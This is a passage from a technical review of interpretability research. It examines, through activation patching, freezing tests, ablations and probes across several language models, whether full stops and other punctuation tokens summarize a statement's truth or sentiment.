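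The Chicago and Toronto prompts cannot show whether the full stop's state holds a verdict or only the city's country. Both statements name Canada, so the city is in Canada exactly when the statement is true. A better test would insert the full stop's state from "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." into the Chicago prompt. If the state holds a verdict, the answer should still move towards TRUE. If it holds only the city's country, the model would compare Japan with Canada and answer FALSE.

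In this test, an answer of FALSE would count against a stored verdict, but an answer of TRUE would not establish one. The activations at the full stop might hold both the city's country and the stated country, not yet compared, so that the patch copies over a matching pair. Even if the model has compared them by the full stop, the result might still be a judgment of how plausible the statement is, or the label the model is about to produce.

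### Choosing where to read truth

Marks and Tegmark used the patching results to decide which hidden states to examine when studying how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. They chose the most downstream state in group (b), the residual stream over the full stop after layer 15. This choice is reasonable because information has accumulated there by that layer and can still affect the answer.

They collected this state for whole datasets of statements, including 1,496 about cities, and plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the datasets they built themselves, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two directions. The separation emerged rapidly in the early-middle layers, but it emerged later for statements with a more complicated structure, such as two city statements joined by "and".

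The full stop was a better position to examine than the word before it. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the main directions sometimes reflected the word itself, and all the statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. This makes sense because the residual stream at "China" still includes the embedding of "China", whereas at the full stop every statement starts from the same embedding.

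The choice of layer mattered less. Marks and Tegmark report that their qualitative results were the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers. In their plots of city statements and their negations, however, the directions separating true from false in the two datasets were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles later, and eventually aligned. They used layer 12 instead of 15 to show the two directions at right angles. The choice of layer might therefore affect whether two datasets appear to share a direction, although a single dataset would look much the same at either layer.

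These readings also differ from the patching experiment in that the statements stood alone, without the labelled examples. Leaving out the examples makes a difference at the full stop, since heads there could otherwise attend to them, but leaving out "This statement is:" does not, because the model processes those words afterwards. The clear separation is more impressive without examples to prime the model. However, patching shows only that the state at the full stop influences the answer when labelled examples come first, while the plots show that truth is readable from that state without them. Connecting the two results requires assuming that the full stop plays the same role in both settings.

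Using layer 15 for other subjects rests on a similar assumption. The published maps cover statements about cities and the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also examined number comparisons and compound statements, but they show no maps for these. They found that true and false statements separate clearly at layer 15 in those datasets. This makes the layer a useful place to read truth, but it does not establish that the model uses the state there when it labels such statements.

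### One pair of prompts and many

The map comes from a single prompt, run once with Chicago and once with Toronto, so some of its detail may be specific to that pair. Toronto is a famous Canadian city, and the model may recognise the match sooner than it would for a less familiar city. Chicago is close to the Canadian border, so "Canada" may be a less obvious error than "Vietnam". The order of the two examples, with FALSE last, could also shift the answer. A sweep over one pair cannot show which features of the map would remain if the cities, the country or the order of the examples changed.

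With many pairs, a researcher can estimate how much the result depends on the choice of statements, usually with the bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new sample of pairs from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average effect. The range that contains 95% of the results indicates how far the average might move with a different selection of pairs. *Deneb-Vritra* gives such intervals for patches on 160 items. Copying the states at certain marker tokens restored less than 5% of the model's preference for the right description before layer 13 and more than half by layer 16. The restored share passed 90% at layer 16 for one set of tasks and at layer 19 for another.

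A narrow transition like this is informative because averaging tends to widen transitions. Suppose the city name abruptly stops mattering at layer 8 in half the pairs and at layer 14 in the other half. The averaged map would show an effect of about 0.5 from layer 8 to layer 13, which looks like a gradual transfer even though no individual pair has one. It helps to publish the spread across pairs next to the average.

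*Represented but misread* (2026) applies this kind of sampling to judgments of truth, using 300 pairs of negated statements. Its prompts put the question before the statement, so the model processes the statement with the task already in context. To find where supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) repairs the base model's judgments, the experiments copied hidden states between two versions of the same model rather than between a true and a false prompt. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states at the statement alone transferred 22% of the improvement at layer 10, 82% at layer 12 and 67% at layer 14. A coarser comparison at layers 8 and 16 could not show where the improvement first appeared. The bootstrap there resampled statements in groups, which is sensible when statements are related, because twenty city pairs that all end in "China", for example, provide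 less independent evidence than twenty pairs with different countries.

Testing more pairs would locate the boundaries of groups (a), (b) and (c) more reliably and show how often patching the full stop is enough to change the answer. More pairs alone would not show what the full stop encodes. If every pair combines one country with two cities, the city's location and the statement's truth always change together, so averaging over a thousand such pairs would separate them no better than the Chicago and Toronto pair does.

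## Why a full stop can hold the verdict

Patching the full stop after "The city of Chicago is in Canada" moves LLaMA-2-13B's answer towards TRUE. The full stop is the same token in both prompts, so attention heads must have copied the information in the patch from earlier words to the full stop. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues call this pattern summarization in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). Heads gather information about a clause at a later token with little relevant meaning of its own, often a comma or full stop, and later heads read it from there instead of from the words themselves. Marks and Tegmark cite this work as an earlier observation of what they saw in group (b), at the end of the statement.

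With summarization, early-layer heads at the full stop in the Chicago prompt would attend to "Chicago" and "Canada" and add what they copy to the residual stream. MLPs at the full stop could then combine the two, and later-layer heads at the colon would attend to the full stop and copy the result. Without summarization, heads at the colon would have to copy the city and the country separately, and the model would have to compare them in whatever layers remained.

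Training could plausibly produce this pattern. A model learns to predict every token in a text, so a hidden state that helps with many later predictions is more useful than one that helps only with the next. If several later tokens depend on the same fact about a clause, the model can compute that fact once and store it. Attention heads can also find a full stop easily, because its embedding marks the end of a sentence whatever the sentence is about. Tigges and colleagues compare summarization to BERT's classification token, whose hidden state represents the whole input. Decoder-only models have no such token, and punctuation may serve a similar purpose.

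Summarization requires that information about the clause reaches the punctuation mark and that the model's answer depends on the information there. Attention heads copy a great deal of information between positions, so the first could easily be true without the second. The work on sentiment tests both.

### From "movie" to the comma

Tigges and colleagues began with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word like "great", or one like "terrible" if the adjective ("incredible") and verb ("enjoyed") are replaced with negative ones. The simplest mechanism would be for attention heads at the last token to read the adjective and verb directly.

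Path patching showed that some heads do this. Of the four heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, three attended mostly to the adjective and the verb, and one of these, head 9.2 (head 2 in layer 9), also attended to the second "movie". The fourth, head 8.5, attended mainly to that "movie". Heads 7.1 and 7.5 supply the information there, attending from "movie" to the adjective and the verb. Altering their outputs only where heads 8.5 and 9.2 read them shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. They had no such effect through other positions.

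These effects are small, and the model clearly also uses the direct route. The summary position here is a noun, "movie", so summarization does not require punctuation. The word has no positive or negative meaning, but it names the thing under review and comes after all the evidence about it.

Punctuation matters more in a longer task. In one story, "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Mary loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". To choose between "excited" and "nervous", the model has to track which of them likes parties. The smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b, with 2.8 billion parameters.

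In Pythia, the most influential heads at the end of the prompt attended to the second "John" and to "feels". Heads at those two positions attended most to the comma after "John hates parties". The information therefore seems to pass through the comma, then through the repeated name or "feels", before reaching the end of the prompt. Some heads, such as 14.4, take part in both steps, attending from the repeated name to the comma and from the end of the prompt to the repeated name.

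### The freezing test

An ordinary patch can't show whether the comma is essential to this route. If a researcher changes "hates" to "loves" and lets the model recompute everything after it, the hidden state at the comma changes too. The effect on the answer then combines what later heads read from the words and from the comma.

Tigges and colleagues separated the effects of the words and the commas by changing the words while holding the commas' activations at their original values. They also changed only the commas. In both cases they patched value vectors, the transformed hidden states that a head passes on from the positions it attends to. They kept the attention weights fixed because heads might otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas.

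| Activations changed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas, with commas frozen | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

If the commas held only a copy of the sentiment that no later head used, changing the words while the commas were frozen would still produce the full 75% drop, and changing the commas alone would do nothing. If all the information had to pass through the commas, changing the words while the commas were frozen would have no effect, and changing the commas alone would produce the full drop. A probe could not distinguish these cases, because it could read the sentiment at the commas in both.

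About half of the effect passes through the commas, and the other half comes from the words without passing through the commas. Tigges and colleagues therefore call the commas a partial bottleneck. The two parts add up to the whole effect because a head's output, with its attention weights fixed, is a weighted sum of value vectors, so changes at different positions add together at that stage.

They also found that the heads reading the two sources are partly different. Some heads responded when the phrases changed, others disproportionately to the commas, and one strongly to both. This division suggests that the model has learned to read summaries as a partly separate skill, since it would be surprising if heads merely attended to any position with a strong sentiment signal.

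### Removing sentiment from real reviews

The party stories follow a template, so Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

They then ablated sentiment by deleting the component of the hidden states along a single direction, at every token and layer. Earlier experiments had identified this direction as one along which positive and negative text differ. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points, to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Deleting the same direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting random directions at all tokens changed the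 results by less than 1%.

Removing sentiment at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. It lowered the logit difference by 18%, only a quarter of the 71% drop from removing it everywhere. Accuracy, like the flip rate, can exaggerate the importance of a change that alters the answer in many close cases. The commas contribute substantially by both measures, even though the researchers did nothing to ensure that commas came at the ends of the phrases that express sentiment.

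Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes everything specific to that comma, lowered accuracy by 19 points and the logit difference by 17%. Removing just one direction had almost the same effect, so most of what the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction. This strongly supports calling their contents a summary of sentiment.

### Distance

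The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant clause was further from the end of the prompt. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text, such as a description of John's red hat, after each statement about parties. They compared the effects of patching the full stop that ended the statement and patching the words before it.

| Irrelevant tokens after the statement | Effect of full stops relative to words |
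|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no added text, the full stops had less than a third of the effect of the words. With 22 added tokens, they had 15% more effect than the words. The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops gained influence or the words lost it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summarization may matter more as models handle longer texts, although they call these results a first step.

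### Facts stored at a full stop

A few words can determine a sentence's sentiment, but a factual sentence has to connect particular things. In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, Chauhan and Geiger (2024) found that a language model can summarize such sentences at punctuation too. After training on RuleTaker, a dataset of short facts and rules followed by questions (for example, "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"), GPT-2 small collected crucial information about sentences and rules at the full stops.

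*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, a follow-up by Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), tests this directly. One text begins with "Dave is nice." and another with "Ben is purple." The researchers copied the hidden state at the first full stop from the second text into the first, then asked the model "Is Ben purple?" The first text doesn't mention Ben, so if the model answers as if it had read about him, it must have obtained the fact from the full stop.

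In GPT-2, this patch worked best at layer 4, by which point patching the words of the sentence had lost most of its effect. Chauhan and colleagues therefore propose that information moves from the sentence to its full stop during the first four layers. The patch also worked best at layer 4 in a DeepSeek model, but it had almost no effect in a Gemma model.

The patched full stop carries a fact rather than a verdict. The model has to accept "Ben is purple" as a premise, which gives an answer only when a question follows. A full stop can evidently store a sentence's content for later use, which makes it more plausible that the full stop in the Chicago prompt stores the two countries without the result of comparing them.

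In ordinary text, the hidden states at punctuation also contain a lot of recoverable information. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) combined a single token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. On Wikipedia fragments, reconstruction was best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns, in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Like a probe, this method shows what a trained model can extract from the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the original model uses that information.

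Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input and measured how well models answered questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. On BABILong, which scatters facts through long irrelevant passages, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 32.2%. The larger drop on long texts would fit the results on distance. But deleting a comma removes a place to store information and also changes the text, and unpunctuated sentences may simply be harder to parse. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the comma in the text and altering only its hidden state.

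### The last word or the full stop

A verdict could form at "Canada" as well as at the full stop, but the hidden states at "Canada" also reflect the word itself. This is why statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together when Marks and Tegmark plotted the last word. Principal component analysis doesn't use the truth labels, so if country names differ from one another more than true statements differ from false ones, the first directions it finds will separate the countries. Even when statements cluster this way, a probe trained with true and false labels might still find truth at the last word, along a direction in which the hidden states vary less.

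Both prompts in the Chicago and Toronto experiment end in "Canada", so the patch leaves the last word's embedding unchanged. If the statements named different countries, copying the state at "Japan" into the position of "Canada" would transfer the word "Japan" along with any verdict, and either could change the answer. The full stop is a better position for such a test because its embedding is the same in both statements, although attention heads may have copied the country's name there.

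The full stop also comes one token after "Canada", so it can receive the results of computation there. Heads at "Canada" could fetch the city's country, MLPs there could compare the two countries, and a head at the full stop could copy the verdict. Group (b) covers both positions, which is compatible with either this sequence or a comparison at the full stop.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of punctuation mark matters little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared prompts that ask whether a statement is correct.

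In the 2026 paper, these prompts normally end in a colon, and a control version ends in a full stop. The directions that best separated true from false statements at the two marks were closely aligned, especially in later layers. Probes show only what is readable at these positions, but the result suggests that a full stop is useful because of where it comes in the text rather than any special property of the symbol.

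### Which tests cover true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark patched the full stop by itself, which corresponds to the sentiment test that changed only the commas. In a later experiment, they shifted all the group (b) states along a direction from a probe, which also changed how the model labelled statements. Both experiments show that changing the end of the statement alone can affect the answer. Neither shows how much the answer would still depend on the earlier words if the end of the statement stayed fixed.

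That would take a freezing test. Marks and Tegmark report none, and no later one on true and false statements has come to light. For the Chicago prompt, it would require three interventions, all with fixed attention weights:

1. Replace the value vectors from the city name to the full stop with those from the Toronto run.
2. Replace those from the city name to "Canada", but keep the full stop's original values.
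3. Replace only those at the full stop.

If the answer depends entirely on what later heads read at the full stop, the third intervention should have the same effect as the first, and the second should have none. If the second has a large effect, later heads also read directly from the city, the country or a token between them. The researcher would have to freeze the full stop at every layer, because otherwise heads there could collect the altered information again in the next layer and pass it on.

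The test could also distinguish between the two positions in group (b). If freezing the full stop removed the effect of patching "Canada", the information at the country's name would reach the answer through the full stop. If the effect remained, later heads would be getting information from "Canada" directly. Even if all the information passed through the full stop, that would not prove that the full stop holds a verdict, because the city's country and the stated country could pass through it without being compared.

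*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) already uses ablation on prompts of this kind, in which the model has to say whether a statement is True or False, with the instruction before the statement and "Answer:" after it. To measure summarization, it would be useful to compare removing a truth direction at every token with removing it only at the full stop, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment.

In the Chicago prompt, the colon comes only four tokens after the full stop. Pythia relied mainly on the words when the relevant sentence was close, so LLaMA-2 may depend on the full stop less in this prompt than it would in a longer one. An easy test would be to add a few irrelevant sentences between the statement and "This statement is:" and see whether that dependence grows.

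### Information that the model leaves unused

Research on rhyme shows why these tests are necessary. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second, which should end with a word that rhymes with "fright". Like the full stop after a statement, the line break after the first line has little meaning of its own and comes just before the model needs the information.

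Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well in the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched in hidden states from a run in which the first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the new word.

In Qwen3-32B, patching the last word at the most effective layer produced the new rhyme in 74% of completions, while patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Patching every layer at once gave 76% for the last word and 1% for the line break. With every layer patched, the line break could not recover its original information between layers, so the model must have taken the rhyme from the last word by a route that did not depend on the line break.

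Patching the line break had no clear effect in any Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the two smallest, patching the last word also had little effect, so the two positions differed clearly only in the models with 4 billion parameters or more. Qwen3 treats the comma and the line break as a single token, so the patch covered both and would have included any summary at the comma.

Rhyme may require less summarizing because it depends on the sound of one word, which later heads can read directly, while the truth of the Chicago statement depends on how two words relate. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B did use the line break. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Gemma's tokenizer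 separates the comma from the line break, and patching the comma had almost no effect, so the summary formed at the line break but not at the comma next to it. The three smaller Gemma-3 models (up to 12 billion parameters) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 showed no such transfer.

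## How the pattern differs between models and datasets

The full stop's influence in LLaMA-2-13B could be specific to that model or to statements about cities. Researchers have run related interventions on other models, but seldom with the same statements and method. The set-up guarantees effects at the swapped word and the final token, so a better way to compare models is to check whether a patch at the end of the statement can also change the answer.

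### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark also made maps for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-70B, and for a second dataset of translation statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." As with Chicago and Toronto, they changed a word to make a false statement true, and each map starts at the changed token. In the 7B and 13B models, patching at the closing punctuation had an effect for both datasets. In the 70B model, it had an effect only for city statements. They call the 70B model's behaviour context-dependent but do not explain it.

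Size alone doesn't predict this result, since the same 70B model behaves differently on two datasets. LLaMA-2-70B also differs from the smaller models in more than size. It has 80 layers, while they have 32 and 40, and its attention heads share keys and values in groups, while theirs don't.

The 70B model may judge translations without a summary. Attention heads at the colon could copy the Spanish and English words separately, leaving the model many layers in which to compare them. If so, preventing those heads from attending to the two quoted words should damage the answer.

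Alternatively, the model may keep copies of the same information at several tokens, such as the English word, the punctuation and "statement", and patching only one position can miss this. Patching all of these tokens together should then have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one separately.

The difference may also come from the particular prompts, because each map uses only one pair and effects can vary a lot between pairs. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in Gemma-3-27B at the best layer, the rate of new rhymes ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Repeating the translation map with a few dozen pairs would show whether the effect is really absent.

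An experiment by Marks and Tegmark lends some support to the idea of several copies. They shifted all the group (b) states along a truth direction while the model labelled Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 1 means that the shifted model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or the reverse. With a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations, the 70B model scored 0.81 for changing FALSE to TRUE and 0.95 for changing TRUE to FALSE. The states at the end of a translation can therefore control this model's answer, even though patching them one at a time showed no summary there. However, adding a vector in many places may force information along a route that the model rarely uses.

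Across all the directions that Marks and Tegmark derived from true and false statements, the 70B model scored 0.54 to 0.81 for switching FALSE to TRUE and 0.89 to 1.03 for switching TRUE to FALSE. Their patching maps cover only the FALSE to TRUE switch, where the effect was weaker. If the model answers TRUE only when the activations at the full stop and some other token both represent the statement as true, a patch at the full stop alone would fail to switch FALSE to TRUE but would switch TRUE to FALSE. Patching from the false translation into the true one would test this and take the same compute as the original map.

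### Subject, object and last token in Llama-3.1 and Mistral

Du and colleagues patched two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and averaged over many pairs. They covered the base model, the instruct model and a version fine-tuned only on example answers. Their seven datasets include cities, translations, the negations of both, and number comparisons. The number of pairs ranges from 11 for translations in Mistral to 487 for statements in Llama that one number is smaller than another.

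In every dataset, patches had a strong influence at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. In a city statement, the object is the country, which is also the statement's last word and one of the two positions in Marks and Tegmark's group (b). Since both prompts in a pair name the same country, both newer models must use the end of the statement to gather information about the city, as LLaMA-2-13B does.

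The two studies seem to disagree about one position, the full stop. Du and colleagues write that influence occurs only at the knowledge-related tokens and the last token, and they do not list the full stop. However, their normalization erases every effect in the lower half of the range, so a full stop that closed 45% of the gap between the two answers could look the same as a token with no influence. An effect of that size is quite possible, since commas carried about half of the total effect in the sentiment experiments by Tigges and colleagues. The maps of Du and colleagues are therefore evidence against a dominant role for the full stop in these models, but not against a moderate one. Their averages before normalization would show whether it has a moderate role.

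Du and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that the full stop has some influence. Based on the patching results, they extracted a truth direction at the last token of the statement, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. For a city statement, that token is the full stop. They then added the direction at this position in layers 8 to 12 of Llama while the model labelled statements. On a scale where 1 means complete confidence in the opposite label, the base model scored 0.83 for cities and between 0.61 and 0.79 for five other datasets. Each direction came from datasets other than the one it was tested on.

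The added vector changed the answer, so later layers must be able to use something relevant from the full stop. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much they normally use it, because vectors added in five successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, and the total change may be several times the usual difference between a true and a false statement.

The two studies describe similar evidence in different terms. Du and colleagues call the influential positions knowledge-storage locations, whereas Marks and Tegmark infer a stored representation of truth. Patching alone supports neither description. Patching an early layer at the city's name amounts to changing the input, so it would affect the output no matter where the model stores its knowledge of geography. At the country's name, a patch may transfer information about which country the city is in, whether the city and country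 match, or whether the statement is true. "Storage" is misleading here because the model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, and patching changes only the activations of a single run.

### What further training changes

Du and colleagues made their maps mainly to find out whether further training moves these positions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the base and instruct maps ranged from 0.98 to 0.998 across the seven datasets. The correlations for Mistral are similar, except for the fine-tuned version that could not judge negated translations. Du and colleagues conclude that further training hardly changes where the models store knowledge.

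Correlations this high are weaker evidence than they appear, because many cells are zero in both maps and both contain the guaranteed effects at the subject and the colon. In an invented example, two maps of 448 cells have the value 1 in the same 60 cells, and one map also has the value 0.5 at the full stop in eight layers. All other cells are zero. The two maps correlate at 0.98, although only one of the models uses the full stop.

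Du and colleagues also report the largest difference in any single cell, which is more sensitive to a change at one position. For city statements, the base and instruct versions of Llama differed by up to 0.4, but by at most 0.2 at the subject and object, so the largest difference was at another token, possibly the colon or the full stop. On two of the other datasets, the largest difference was 0.5. The broad layout stays the same after further training, but these differences are large enough that there could be a real change at one position.

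Matching positions also do not guarantee that two models encode information there in the same way. To test this, Du and colleagues copied hidden states between a base model and its further-trained version. Patching states from the base model into the further-trained model almost always restored the difference between TRUE and FALSE, but patching in the opposite direction often failed to. They infer that further training preserves the base model's representations and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

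Copying states into the base model did work in the newer experiment in *Represented but misread*. It used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which some base models judge badly. The experiment measured sensitivity (d′), which is zero if a model's answers do not separate true statements from false ones and negative if they rank false statements above true ones. The base version of Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 4.54, the highest value possible in the test.

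The table gives the share of the improvement that came from replacing the states at all the statement's tokens together, and the share that came from replacing the states at all the tokens after the statement.

| Model | Layers | Largest share carried by the statement's tokens | Share carried by the tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82%, at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
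| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23%, at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19%, at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45%, at layer 12 | 100% at layer 20 |

In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement by the middle layers. The models differed in the earlier layers. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly changed how the model encodes the statement. This held even when the statement came before the question in the prompt, so the change did not come only from processing the statement with the question already in context. In Apertus, the change appeared mainly in the tokens after the statement. In Gemma 3 12B, the question and instruction before the statement carried 90% of the improvement at layer 16, and the tokens after the statement carried only 9%.

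The results for Gemma need some caution because its base models assigned only 19% and 26% of their probability to the two answer words. The direction of a patch also matters in Gemma 3 4B, because the improved model's statement states were nearly indispensable to the improvement but far from sufficient to produce it. Copying them into the base model transferred at most 19% of the improvement. Copying the base model's statement states into the improved model at layer 11 removed almost all of it, lowering d′ from 3.42 to 0.09.

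These results don't necessarily contradict the failed patches of Du and colleagues, because replacing many positions at once transfers more than replacing a single hidden state. The experiments also use different measures. A patch that pushes every answer towards FALSE lowers the log-probability difference, but it leaves d′ unchanged as long as true statements still score higher than false ones. The newer experiment also locates only what training changed, and the model may compute whether a statement is true somewhere else. Because the experiment didn't patch the full stop separately, it can't show whether OLMo 2 stores the improvement at the full stop or at the words.

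### Punctuation in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2026) gives the most direct comparison of punctuation across model families. It is the published version of the study that transferred "Ben is purple" through a full stop. The study used GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. Before fine-tuning, these models correctly answered 27% to 45% of RuleTaker questions, which have three possible answers (True, False and Unknown). Fine-tuning on RuleTaker raised accuracy to 96% for GPT-2 and Gemma and 93% for DeepSeek.

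Chauhan and colleagues then replaced hidden states with zeros, one layer at a time. They zeroed only the full stops and the question mark to test whether punctuation is necessary, and zeroed all the other tokens to test whether it is sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 (the paper elsewhere gives 22), and in none of Gemma's. In Gemma's layers 12, 15 and 17, it was sufficient but not necessary.

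The result for GPT-2 has limited relevance to the full stop because it also covers the question mark. When the researchers tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. The question mark ends the prompt, like the colon in the Chicago prompt, and by the last layers the final token has to contain what the model needs for its answer. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, while at layer 7 keeping only the full stops was enough for high accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

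Zeroing can also disrupt a model for reasons other than missing information. At layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when the researchers zeroed every token except the question mark, but poorly when they zeroed only the full stops. Accuracy fell as they restored more of the other tokens. Chauhan and colleagues propose that these tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the cause, a model that does worse with more of its original states is not working normally, so the count of five layers is not a reliable measure of how much GPT-2 ordinarily depends on punctuation.

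Patching the first full stop did almost nothing in Gemma. In DeepSeek, it produced the answer appropriate to the other text in about 60% of cases at layer 4, but in just over 20% at most other layers. Patching the whole first sentence worked well in the early layers of all three models and much less well in later layers. Gemma evidently moves information out of the sentence too, but not through this full stop.

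Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows may need to compress text early, which would explain why GPT-2 relies on punctuation most and Gemma least. Their own figures do not fit this well, because DeepSeek relies on punctuation more than Gemma even though its window is longer (16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Gemma and about 1,000 for GPT-2). They also mention that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model, and they call all these explanations speculative.

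Model size cannot be the whole explanation, although it matches the order, since LLaMA-2-13B is far larger than any of these models and uses its full stop. Gemma models can also use boundary tokens, as Gemma-3-27B did with the line break in the rhyming task. Fine-tuning may also have caused the difference. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but fine-tuned the other two models with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Updating all the weights on thousands of short sentences that end in full stops could have taught GPT-2 to summarize each sentence at its full stop. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with LoRA and Gemma with full weight updates would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

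The RuleTaker task also differs from judging a statement about Chicago. A RuleTaker prompt supplies the facts, and the model has to keep them available for a question that comes later. In the Chicago prompt, the model has to recall which country the city is in, and the labelled examples have already shown what the question will be. A model could use full stops for one of these tasks and not the other, as LLaMA-2-70B seems to do with cities and translations.

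### The depth at which truth becomes readable

Probes allow comparisons across more models, although they show only that information is available. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) looked for a truth direction in every layer of four models, using 128 true and false arithmetic statements, and tested whether the direction reached an AUC of 0.90 on statements not used to fit it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

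| Model | First layer to reach 0.90 | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18 of 36 | 50% |

Truth becomes readable between layers 14 and 21 in all four models, which is a fairly narrow range. The 70-billion-parameter model stands out only when depth is measured as a percentage of total layers, because it has 59 layers left after that point. Comparing models by relative depth can therefore suggest a difference in processing that comes mostly from the total number of layers. Bae read the states at the last token of a question, so these figures do not show when truth becomes readable at a full stop.

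The result can depend as much on the data and criterion as on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each group, and found the clearest separation at layer 12, counting from zero. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probe accuracy for the same model peaked at layer 16 on statements joined by "and" or "or", two layers later than on simple statements. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe designed to allow for negation plateaued at layer 21 on statements joined this way.

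A direction can also separate true from false statements at an earlier layer in one dataset than in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a probe that classified simple factual statements almost perfectly from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, it labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true, and it worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. So even if true and false statements about cities separate at an early layer, the model may not yet represent truth in general there.

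In small models, instruction tuning seems to have little effect on how well probes can tell true statements from false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fitted probes to the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The highest AUC was 0.868 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 0.865 for its instruct version. For Gemma-2, it was 0.895 for the base model and 0.898 for the instruct version. Size made more difference, as the highest AUC for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.785.

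Patching and variance results sometimes agree. Du and colleagues used patching to choose layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the layer that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* selected by variance alone. The results agree less well in LLaMA-2-7B. The variance measure had a clear peak only for translations, with little separation on other topics, yet Marks and Tegmark found a patching effect at the end of statements about cities too. A patch copies the entire hidden state, so it can change the answer even when true and false statements do not form two well-separated groups.

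### Influential positions by model

The table lists the interventions on statements and short texts. Each of the four studies used a different method, so a difference between their rows may come from the method as much as from the model.

| Model | Data | Influential positions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | Cities, translations | Swapped word, end of statement, colon | Single-state patches, one pair per map (Marks and Tegmark) |
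| LLaMA-2-70B | Cities | Swapped word, end of statement, colon | Same |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Translations | Swapped word and colon; end of statement only when many states were shifted together | Single-state patches and an added truth direction (Marks and Tegmark) |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Seven datasets, including cities and translations | Subject, object, last token of the prompt; a moderate effect at the full stop would not appear | Averaged patches, lower half of the range set to zero (Du and colleagues) |
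| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | RuleTaker | Full stops in early layers, question mark in late ones | Zeroing and patching (Chauhan and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, fine-tuned | RuleTaker | First sentence in early layers, its full stop mainly at layer 4 | Same |
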